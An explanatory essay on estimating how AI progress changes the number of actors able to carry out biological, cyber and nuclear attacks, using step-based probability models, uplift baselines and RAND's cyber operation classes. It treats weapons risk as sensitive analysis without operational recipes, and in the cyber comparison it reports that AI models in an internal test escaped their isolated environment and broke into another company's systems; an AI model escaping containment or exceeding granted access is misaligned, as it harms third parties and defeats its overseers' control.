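# How AI progress changes who can carry out highly dangerous tasks

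## What is being estimated

One question in research on AI misuse is how many people, groups and states could carry out highly destructive acts, and how AI progress changes that number. Some of these acts, such as making a pandemic virus or breaking into a well-defended computer network, have so far required a rare combination of skill, money and patience. General-purpose AI might supply part of the skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

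Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people in the world could make a certain dangerous virus today, all of them specialists with years of training and the necessary equipment. Then a developer releases a better general AI model, which can explain published methods to people with less training and help them find out why an experiment failed. The quantity to estimate is how many people could make the virus after the release. It might be 5,100 or 500,000, and a government would want to know which. A similar question arises in computer security. *The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, describes finding subtle software flaws by reading source code as work that had long depended on "scarce human expertise".

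A capable actor is a person, group or state that could complete a specified harmful task if it tried, whether or not it wants to. All 5,000 specialists in the example are capable actors, but almost none is a danger to anyone, so counting capable actors is only the first step in estimating risk.

### Four quantities

The harm to expect from one kind of attack depends on how many actors are capable, what share of them try, how often each one repeats the attempt, and how much harm an attempt does. As a product:

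expected harm per year = N × r × k × h

N is the number of capable actors. The attempt rate, r, is the share of them who try in a given year, k is the number of attempts each of those people makes that year, and h is the average harm per attempt, counting failures as zero. If one in 100,000 capable people made a single attempt each year, the 5,000 specialists would make about one attempt every twenty years. At the same attempt rate, 500,000 capable people would make about five a year.

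But the figure of five a year assumes that the newcomers behave like the specialists, and they may not. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Part of the answer may be that few people have both skill and malice. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggests that the two may be negatively correlated, because somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. He worries that AI will break this correlation by giving malicious but unskilled people the abilities of a trained virologist. If he is right, the newcomers have a higher attempt rate than the specialists, and scaling up N alone understates the danger. Tests of AI models cannot settle whether he is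 right, because his claim is about people's motives.

Published risk models separate people who are capable from people who try at different stages, which makes their headline numbers easy to misread. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk from cyber attacks into the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Its "number of actors" covers only those who attack, so it corresponds to N × r. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts with everyone who has a given level of training, takes the share who could make a virus, allows for those whom the authorities would stop, and only then applies the share who would try. A reader who compared the two models' "actor" figures directly could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

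Righetti's model has no separate term for repeated attempts. That seems reasonable for a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic, who may well get only one attempt, but it would be a serious omission for cyber crime. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 forecast of AI-assisted attacks, describes two properties of AI systems that explain why. A system is efficient if it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could, and scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it complete many more instances of the task. Efficiency brings in actors who previously lacked the resources for the attack. Scalability lets actors who could already attack do so far more often, so k rises even if N does not change.

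Spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim, illustrates both. Automating the research and writing would let people attempt it who lack the skill or do not even speak the victim's language. It would also let an experienced fraudster send tailored messages in bulk, which might make it worthwhile to pursue targets that previously did not justify the labour. The same forecast adds that AI may raise willingness, since an attacker who expects to stay anonymous and never see the victim has less to hold them back. AI could therefore change all four quantities at once, and evidence about one is of little use for estimating the other three.

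### The skill floor and the ceiling of harm

The risk that more actors become capable of an attack is different from the risk that already capable actors carry out a worse one. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) contains the best-known version of this distinction in biology. AI can lower the skill floor, which is the least skill and resources an actor needs to complete the task. It can also raise the ceiling of harm, which is the worst outcome the most capable actors can bring about.

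Sandbrink associated the lower floor with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it to non-experts, and mention variables the user did not know to ask about. He thought later AI laboratory assistants might also teach some tacit knowledge, the skill people learn through practice and mentoring and that written instructions do not fully convey.

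He associated the higher ceiling with biological design tools, his term for systems that learn from biological data and can help design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that these tools mainly strengthen people who are already sophisticated, because turning a design into something physical takes skill, time and money. The fear is that such people could make a pathogen worse than anything evolution has produced. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, raised this concern when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that AI might help even a state such as Russia build worse things than the world has seen. In that case, AI would make an already capable actor more dangerous without increasing the number of capable actors.

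These two effects combine to give four possible cases. Without either kind of tool, a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools alone extend what the best-equipped actors can do. With both, more people can reach a higher ceiling of harm. Sandbrink also described how a higher ceiling could raise the attempt rate. He attributes Iraq's decision not to use its biological weapons partly to doubt about whether they would work, so a more predictable weapon might tempt a state that had held back.

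Sandbrink's scheme does not tie each effect strictly to one type of software. He thought language models might become plain-language interfaces to design tools, help people turn designs into physical agents, or eventually outperform the specialised tools at design. He also noted that design tools would lower the floor if their designs worked without laboratory validation. In 2026, general models that run specialised software are bringing the first of these possibilities closer, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, covers language models, protein and genome models, AI agents and automated laboratories together.

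However, a review's grouping of the tools is weak evidence about who can use them. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses a 2026 project in which AI models designed whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The work still needed expert researchers, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening. So the categories of software are blurring, but it is much less clear that the groups of people who can use them are too. Sandbrink's distinction survives only as a difference between two effects. The same general model could lower the floor for a student and raise the ceiling for a state laboratory, so an analyst has to estimate each effect separately.

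### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much using AI, instead of the tools an actor already had, raises the actor's chance of success or reduces the time or cost of the task. The baseline is what the same actor could do without the AI system under study, usually with the internet alone. If a student has a 5% chance of completing a laboratory procedure with a search engine and a 15% chance with a chatbot, the baseline is 5% and the uplift is ten percentage points.

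The baseline is easy to forget. Sandbrink mentions a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The exercise could not measure uplift because no comparison group looked for the same information on the internet.

Not everyone likes the word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support and because different research communities use it for different questions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) keeps the word and defines it as a ratio:

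U = performance of the human with AI ÷ performance of the human alone

For the student, U is 3. If the unaided score is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a flag for a newly capable actor, which calls for the highest scrutiny. The flag is a sensible warning, but small trials will trigger it too easily. If none of 20 unaided volunteers succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

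A ratio is also the wrong measure for a head count. Suppose the share of people able to do a task doubles from 0.01% to 0.02% in a group of a million, and rises from 40% to 60% among 1,000 trained technicians. The ratio is higher for the larger group, at 2 compared with 1.5, but that group gains only 100 capable people, while the technicians gain 200. The change in N for each group is the difference between its earlier and later shares, multiplied by the group's size.

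The estimate also depends on what the baseline includes. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes a developer's threshold that counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and those tools may well include other AI models. With that baseline, ten successive models could each add a little uplift without any of them crossing the threshold, even if together they made the task much easier. A baseline of existing tools suits a company deciding whether to release one more model, but estimating how far AI has changed the number of capable actors requires a comparison with no AI at all.

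### A named actor and a named task

CSIS uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the rungs are the expertise, money, materials, staff and access that the actor needs to reach it. AI can add rungs, but actors start from different heights and lack different rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment is useless to somebody without centrifuges but may help a state that has a civilian nuclear programme. A leading virologist may learn almost nothing from a chatbot that would help a biology graduate overcome a serious obstacle. The claim that a model provides uplift is therefore incomplete without a specified actor and task.

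The task also needs a defined end point. In Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity expert at the University of Maryland, argues that a bioterror attack would still be difficult for someone who had managed to make a virus. He was responding to the biologist Kevin Esvelt's 2021 testimony to a US House subcommittee, and he called the danger "unbelievably exaggerated". Even if Leitenberg is wrong about the size of the risk, making a virus and starting an epidemic with it are separate achievements, so the people capable of each must be counted separately.

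Some proposed thresholds meet this standard better than others. The developer's wording in the review of company policies names an actor (someone who is not a subject-matter expert) and a task (reliably producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon). But it sets the threshold at "material uplift", and the reviewers complain that the company never defines "material". Righetti's threshold would be met if, in a randomised trial, AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) also specify the time. They consider what would follow if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an "elite exploit", meaning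 code that can take control of very widely used software without any action by the victim. Both numerical thresholds are hypothetical, but a trial could show whether a model had crossed them, which is not possible for a threshold that depends on an undefined term like "material".

An actor also has to be able to use the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos was in the spring of 2026. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numerical values it learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Sandbrink lists ProGen2, a protein design tool, among the openly released models. Users of an open-weight model can remove any safeguards the developer added, so it may produce a very different number of capable actors than an equally capable frontier model behind a company's controls.

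Access also changes over time because the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls, which lets more actors reach that level (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys more performance, which helps the leaders too (the performance effect). Defenders can prepare during the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available.

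The estimate is made in stages. An analyst splits the task into steps, looks for those at which most attempts fail, and counts who can complete the task now and who is close. The analyst then considers measurements of what AI adds, first in biology and then in cyber attacks, and judges when each group of actors will get the capability. Using assumptions about motive and opportunity, the analyst converts the resulting count into a chance of attack and compares it with the record of real attacks. The last stage is to apply the estimate to policy, especially the choice between limiting access and preparing defences.

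## Splitting the task into steps

Breaking into a company's network or making a virus takes a series of quite different steps, and a general AI model will help with some of them much more than others. Nearly every such task involves planning, reading technical literature, writing code, and finding out why something failed. Models can get better at this work without being trained on weapons, because programmers and scientists pay for the same help. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) make this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that specialised software appears only where some industry wants to buy it. Developers of general models have a commercial reason to improve mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning all at once, and some of that competence carries over to weapons work.

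### Abilities that rise together

If this is right, models that do better on one kind of test should usually do better on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on seventeen benchmarks (standard tests). The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

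Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations scored on all twelve tests, every pair of tests correlated positively, and one underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten tests, but its data come from the same leaderboard, so it is hardly separate evidence.

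The tests agree partly because models have improved over time. A model from 2019 does worse than a model from 2025 on almost anything, so tests that include both will rank them in the same order whatever they measure. When Zhu removed the trend with release date, the main factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. The trend makes it harder to study what the tests measure, but it is useful for predicting the effects of the next few years of progress, since it means that newer models have tended to be better at everything.

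Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two possible explanations for why scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. The post finds a little evidence for the second. After general capability, the next largest pattern in the scores distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks (those in which the model acts over many steps, using software tools) but weaker at advanced mathematics, and most of these are Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the gains apparently did not spread to mathematics.

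Other results also suggest limits to the spread. Zhu could predict a model's score on a withheld test slightly better from several factors than from one, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, although some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. In a contingent world, a dangerous skill would arrive only when a developer paid for something that overlapped with it. Coding and troubleshooting would still arrive, because they sell, but skill at an unusual laboratory procedure might not.

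Anthropic describes a case in which general improvements to a model gave it a dangerous specialist skill. According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the company did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to attack software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

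The UK's AI Security Institute also found a step up in its own cyber tests. The commentator thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model also rose above the trend on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, as we would expect if Carlini and colleagues' explanation is right. But outsiders cannot inspect the training. Even if no one trained the model on attacks, developers train their models heavily on code. Attacking software is closely related to writing it, much more so than laboratory work is.

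### Why the gains are uneven

Developers improve a model partly by having it try a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, which requires a way to tell success from failure. A computer can run a program and check its output in seconds, thousands of times over. If the task is to keep a cell culture alive, somebody has to do the work at a bench and wait for days. CSIS gives this as a reason why cyber capabilities have advanced faster than others, because training favours skills that are "relatively easy to validate". CSIS asserts this link without testing it, but the cyber evidence is consistent with it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on flaws in how programs handle memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm whether such a flaw is real. All 112 reports from Opus 4.6 that they sent to Firefox described real bugs.

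A model's strengths depend on where its developer spends effort as well as on how easily answers can be checked. Many mathematical answers are easy to check, yet the Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis were relatively weak at mathematics. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting profile "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level science questions but have trouble reasoning about physical space or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Both weaknesses matter to a person who needs help in a laboratory.

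### Multiplying the chances

Since AI improves some steps faster than others, an analyst needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is the serial model, in which the actor must get through every step and the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances at each one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier steps also passes that one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes such a chain for biology, running from an intention and an idea, through biological data and a live agent, to testing and release. Peppin and colleagues objected that research at the time measured access to information, typically an early step, and that no study connected this access to success at the later ones.

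An invented task with five steps shows why the connection matters. Two of them depend on information, and AI improves only those.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | With perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining materials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finding a sound method | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Adapting it to the equipment at hand | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Doing the physical work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Finishing without being stopped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
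| **Whole task** | **0.45%** | **4.05%** | **5%** |

Tripling the chance of success at each of two steps makes the whole task nine times as likely to succeed. But the chance of completing the other three steps is only 5%, so more than 95% of attempts still fail, and further improvement in the information cannot raise the success rate above 5%. People who quote the ninefold rise and people who quote the failure rate may seem to disagree, but they are describing the same result.

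At 5%, the obstacle is the physical work. It is a hard step, meaning one at which most attempts fail. Righetti's bioterrorism model also includes hard steps. If a later AI system or a better laboratory raised the chance of success at this step from 0.2 to 0.4, the figure in the middle column would double to 8.1%. Without the help on information, the same improvement would raise the overall chance only from 0.45% to 0.9%. Gains at different steps multiply, so a model that seems to do little for an attacker today can become more important when something else changes.

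The result also depends on the actor's starting point. Suppose a trained technician with a laboratory has chances of success of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 at the same five steps, or about 13% overall. Raising the two information steps to 0.9 increases the technician's overall chance to about 29%. That is 2.25 times as high, compared with nine times for the novice, but the technician gains 16 percentage points and the novice fewer than four. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly observes that states may get less relative uplift because they start from a higher level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialist staff and advanced equipment are available to use it.

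CSIS illustrates this dependence on the actor with a ladder and a gate, and cautions that the gate's height represents difficulty, not how bad the outcome would be. The picture misleadingly suggests that each rung AI adds brings the actor closer by the same amount. The chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of completing each step, so help with a step that was already easy changes almost nothing, and a single step with no chance of success keeps the overall chance at zero.

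### Retries, correlated failures and outsourcing

The table assumes that the actor gets one try at each step. If each try independently has chance p of success, the chance of passing a step in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Five tries at the physical work raise its chance of success from 0.2 to about 0.67, which raises the chance of completing the whole task with AI help from 4.05% to nearly 14%. The 5% limit rises to about 17%.

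Retries cost least where a computer can do the work and check whether it succeeded. In Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs of Mythos Preview cost less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. At such prices, a low success rate per run offers little protection. In a laboratory, each failure uses up time and materials, and the experimenter may not learn what went wrong. An attacker who has to buy more supplies is also more likely to be noticed.

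The formula for retries doesn't hold when failures share a cause. An average success rate of 0.2 might mean that everyone succeeds one time in five, or that a fifth of people always succeed and the rest never do because they lack a skill that repetition alone won't teach. In the second case, retries don't raise the success rate.

Correlation between steps matters even more for counting capable actors. Suppose a tenth of some population can pass one step and a tenth can pass another. If the abilities are independent, one person in a hundred can pass both, but if the same trained people pass both, one in ten can. An analyst who multiplies averages for a whole population will therefore tend to count too few capable actors, since people who have one of the skills in a specialty usually have the others. AI could also create correlations, because a thousand novices who rely on the same model may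 all get the same wrong advice and fail at the same step. A better model could then remove the obstacle for many of them at once.

An actor who outsources a step doesn't need the skill to do it, only a supplier who will accept the job and do it properly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge. It defends testing knowledge against critics who saw equipment and materials as the true bottleneck in biology, arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck. But the customer still has to know what to order, and the supplier sees part of the project, which makes the step harder to conceal.

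### Cyber, biological and nuclear attacks compared

Sorting the steps into five kinds shows how differently the same AI model bears on different attacks.

| Kind of step | Cyber attack | Biological weapon | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Code that a model can read, run and test | Published science that a model can explain and adapt | Open literature, with help possible on design and plant operation |
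| Hands-on skill | Little, since the work is digital | Laboratory technique learned through practice | Precision manufacturing and specialised engineering |
| Materials | Computers, paid computing time, access to the target | Biological materials, equipment, a laboratory | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and large plants to make it |
| Organisation | One person or a small team, with AI agents doing some of the work | Specialists who can combine their skills | A state's authority, staff and industry |
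| Concealment | Staying unnoticed in the network and hard to identify afterwards | Suppliers' checks, and secrecy that keeps colleagues apart | Fuel production is conspicuous, final assembly much less so |

Cyber attack is the case where better software can raise nearly every factor in the product. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS says the models climbed much of the cyber ladder autonomously. Some steps are still hard, and an attack on a defended organisation takes more than an exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that keeps different customers' programs apart in the cloud, but could not turn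 it into a working exploit.

In biology, a model can do much of the informational work but little of the rest. For a nuclear weapon, the obstacle is getting fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction). Models might help with the design, but a private group without this material has practically no chance of obtaining it. Because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, it stays practically zero even with good advice about the other steps.

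### Why states gain most in the nuclear case

Allison and Herzog think that AI may guide less experienced staff through parts of nuclear design and manufacture that used to require specialists. They also expect it to help with decisions about enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and they suggest that automated manufacturing could reduce the visible signs of a weapons programme. All this assumes a state that already has some relevant capability. They count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the complete fuel cycle and have not built a weapon. CSIS also concludes from their work that the states likely to gain are those that already have scientific staff, industry or civilian nuclear plants.

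Most of those ten states are probably capable actors already, but AI may change whether they try and whether anybody notices. Allison and Herzog model this as a race between two indices, P for a state's ability to evade detection and D for others' ability to detect it. P starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits imposed by materials and physics. D starts at 50 and rises to 59 in two steps over a decade. As P − D grows, the chance of detection falls, though never below 10%. Each of the ten states has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, or 5% a year for the group.

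The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years depends on how fast P grows. It is 0.17 if P at first doubles every three years, 0.26 if it doubles every 25 months, and 0.40 if it doubles every seven months, a rate the two scholars take from recent AI progress. They then let the attempt rate rise to as much as four times its starting value once evasion is far ahead of detection. This increase represents two or three more states losing their fear of discovery. In the fastest scenario, it raises the expected number to 1.44, which corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt. Large early investments in detection lower that number to 0.90, and they are far more effective when P grows slowly.

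These figures are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog offer the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction. The fastest scenario applies the pace of AI progress to a state's whole ability to hide a programme, including machinery and materials that improve much more slowly. The ceiling on P only partly corrects for this, because P reaches it within about three years. Another objection is that states will adopt AI slowly, as they did earlier technologies that required tacit knowledge and strong institutions. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is in everyday commercial use, so most states will already have people who know how to work with it. That seems fair for the software, but not for the enrichment plants.

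### Tacit knowledge and the record of weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, has studied why biological weapons programmes so often disappointed the governments that paid for them. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues against the common belief that knowledge about these weapons passes easily from one group to another. Her later book of the same name (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) draws on interviews with people from the former American and Soviet-era programmes. She describes development as difficult, slow and expensive, and says the results rarely matched expectations however much a state invested. In her chapter titles, she sums up the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration".

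These cases are persuasive because neither superpower was short of scientists, money or materials. According to a summary of her views from George Mason University (2024), much of the difficulty lies in how scientists share practices and learn from one another. In her 2012 article, she finds the same constraints in the smaller efforts of South Africa and of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, and adds that secrecy makes these constraints worse by restricting who can learn from whom.

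Having the instructions for a task is not always enough to carry it out. Sandbrink writes that one important reason Aum failed to make an anthrax weapon was that the member responsible could not turn a harmless vaccine strain into a dangerous one, although he had the relevant protocols. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, written well before ChatGPT, draws on interviews with the group that synthesised poliovirus. It reports that repeating the work was slow and very challenging even for virologists who knew the system.

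How much tacit knowledge AI can replace depends on its kind, and Sandbrink distinguishes three. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and he expects AI assistants to have little effect on it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but seldom write down. Communal knowledge comes from combining several fields. An assistant that gives tailored instructions and draws on many disciplines might supply much of the last two.

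Commercial products can also replace some skilled manual work. A laboratory kit comes with measured ingredients and a fixed procedure, so the user has fewer judgements to make. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recounts that synthesising DNA once required specialised facilities, but customers can now order synthetic DNA from a company. The same review describes junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with an AI assistant, and a two-armed robot that grew cell cultures about as well as people do. An October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) says that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote users, can shorten some work from months to hours. It warns that skills which used to be a barrier may therefore spread more widely.

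Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not accept that AI removes the barrier, because new tools require new expertise. This is a good objection for a specialised instrument that only its builders understand, but it has less force for a chatbot that can explain how to use both itself and the instrument. The review also mentions an opposing analysis, which calls tacit barriers overstated and shows that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. But accurate written guidance was also available to Aum, and the harder test is whether a novice who has the guidance succeeds. In a wet-laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' success at the tasks.

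AI may weaken the organisational part of the argument more than the part about manual skill. If large programmes struggled because specialists didn't pool what they knew, then a model that can give some help in every specialism reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. A smaller group is also easier to keep secret. Nobody has shown this in a weapons programme, and people would still have to do the physical work. Sandbrink also suggests that if people come to believe AI has made a laboratory feat achievable, more of them may attempt it and one may succeed, even if AI has taught them nothing.

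## Counting who can do it now and who is close

The chance of completing a step depends on who attempts it, so an analyst needs a list of actors as well as a list of steps. Lone individuals are usually best grouped by training. For a biological task, the groups might be people with no scientific education, science graduates, biologists from neighbouring fields, and specialists who have done closely related work. Access to equipment also matters and does not always match training, so a technician with a laboratory may be more capable than a retired professor without one.

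Organisations need different categories from individuals. Members of a small group can combine their skills, so the group may have all the skills it needs even if no single member does. A criminal organisation has an income and can pay people to work full-time. A state can do the same on a larger scale, and it also makes the laws its staff work under. Budget is a convenient way to rank states because outsiders can at least estimate it. Groups are harder to count than individuals. Ten colleagues who could complete the task only together count as one capable actor, but each of them might also succeed in some other team, so there may be more potential teams than people.

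### Five classes of cyber operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on how to stop thieves from copying the parameters of AI models, sorts cyber attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions to study the theft of research ideas.

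| Category | People | Time | Budget | Resources at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the target |
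| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

OC1 and OC2 each describe one person, but the OC2 attacker is more skilled and better prepared. An OC3 operation is organised and has a hundred times the budget of OC2. The budget rises only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, but an OC4 operation also has legal cover and can intercept communications, which a criminal group cannot gain through money alone. OC5 staff know things that public researchers have not yet discovered.

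Insiders don't fit this scheme well. A disgruntled employee has far less skill and money than a crime syndicate, but RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment. An estimate of AI's effect should separate them, because a chatbot can supply technical skill but not access, and the employee already has access and may lack only the skill.

The categories also describe operations, and one actor may carry out operations in several categories. A capable hacker group might make an OC3 attack on a prized target and OC2 attacks on everyone else. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it counts only a handful of OC5 operations worldwide. An analyst estimating N should therefore place each actor in the highest category it can reach and use k for the number of operations.

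RAND based its analysis on interviews with 32 experts and describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum. The experts agreed more closely about what OC1 to OC3 actors could do than about what OC4 and OC5 actors could do, which is unsurprising because states hide their best operations. The descriptions of OC4 and OC5 are therefore the least reliable.

Budgets are better for ranking states than for working out what each could do. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 limit of $10 million each. The actual number could be lower, because some of that money goes to infrastructure, or higher, because a state that has already built its tools can make another attack for much less than the first one cost.

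The scheme can account for AI without changing its definitions. An OC3 operation is one "comparable to" the work of ten professionals, and the definition doesn't require ten humans. If one hacker with a set of AI agents can do what used to take ten people, that hacker moves from OC2 towards OC3 without hiring anyone. Such moves change the number of actors in each class.

A count of capable actors also has to specify the target's defences, because an actor able to attack a careless company may still fail against a careful one. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several attack methods feasible even for OC1, mainly because those methods rely on mistakes by the target.

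### Baseline counts

No register lists the people who could complete a harmful task, so analysts make a rough estimate by counting people who have the relevant qualification, have published relevant papers, or hold relevant jobs. Suppose that, in an invented laboratory specialism, universities award 600 doctorates a year and a career lasts thirty years. Counting qualifications gives 18,000 people. Suppose also that 9,000 people have published a paper using the technique in the past decade, and that 5,000 people hold jobs that require it.

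All three figures could be accurate and still be poor estimates of N. The 18,000 include people who left the laboratory decades ago, and exclude technicians who learned the work without a doctorate. The author count includes statisticians who never touched the equipment, and may miss skilled people at companies and military laboratories who never publish. The job count leaves out students and recent retirees. An analyst also has to define "could", because far more people have a one in ten chance of success within five years than an even chance within six months.

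Comparing the lists gives some idea of how many people are missing from them. If 3,000 names appear on both the author list and the job list, then a third of the authors hold such jobs. If the same share of specialists who do not publish hold them, the 5,000 posts imply a total of 15,000 specialists. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method probably gives too low a figure here, because people in research jobs are more likely to publish. It also cannot count the staff of a secret programme who appear on no list.

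Kevin Esvelt, whose congressional testimony Leitenberg criticised, estimates that perhaps 30,000 scientists are able to build a dangerous virus. Popular Science calls this a "back-of-the-napkin" estimate. Esvelt infers ability from training. One member of Aum Shinrikyo, Endo, was a virologist, and the cult apparently tried and failed to obtain Ebola virus. Synthetic DNA has since become widely available, and Esvelt says he can hardly imagine a virologist with graduate training from Kyoto University being unable to assemble an influenza virus today.

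That is plausible for one well-trained virologist, but less so for everyone with a similar qualification. Even experienced virologists found the poliovirus synthesis hard to repeat. Esvelt's count of 30,000 scientists would fall to 3,000 if only a tenth of them would succeed within a year, and it would be too low if many biologists from neighbouring fields would also succeed. Righetti's model also starts from levels of training and has the same uncertainty, so such numbers are best read as orders of magnitude.

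RAND reports that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. This is a count of jobs, so it is of little use for estimating N, the number of actors capable of a cyber attack. China counts as one actor however many hackers it employs, unless some of them would also attack on their own.

An analyst also has to count the people who are close, meaning those a particular improvement in AI would make capable. The people who know most about the subject aren't necessarily the closest. If AI supplies information but no manual skill, a laboratory technician who has never studied viruses may be closer than a theorist who specializes in them. In the earlier five-step example, AI raised the technician's chance of success from 13% to 29%, while the novice's stayed below 5%. If "capable" means having at least a 25% chance, only the technician was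 close.

### A minimum level of skill

A simple model shows how a small change in difficulty can have a large effect on the count. Suppose each person's skill at the task is a single number, and anyone above some minimum can do it. Then

N = M × P(skill > T)

where M is the size of the population and T is the minimum skill. An AI system that helps everyone equally has the same effect as lowering T.

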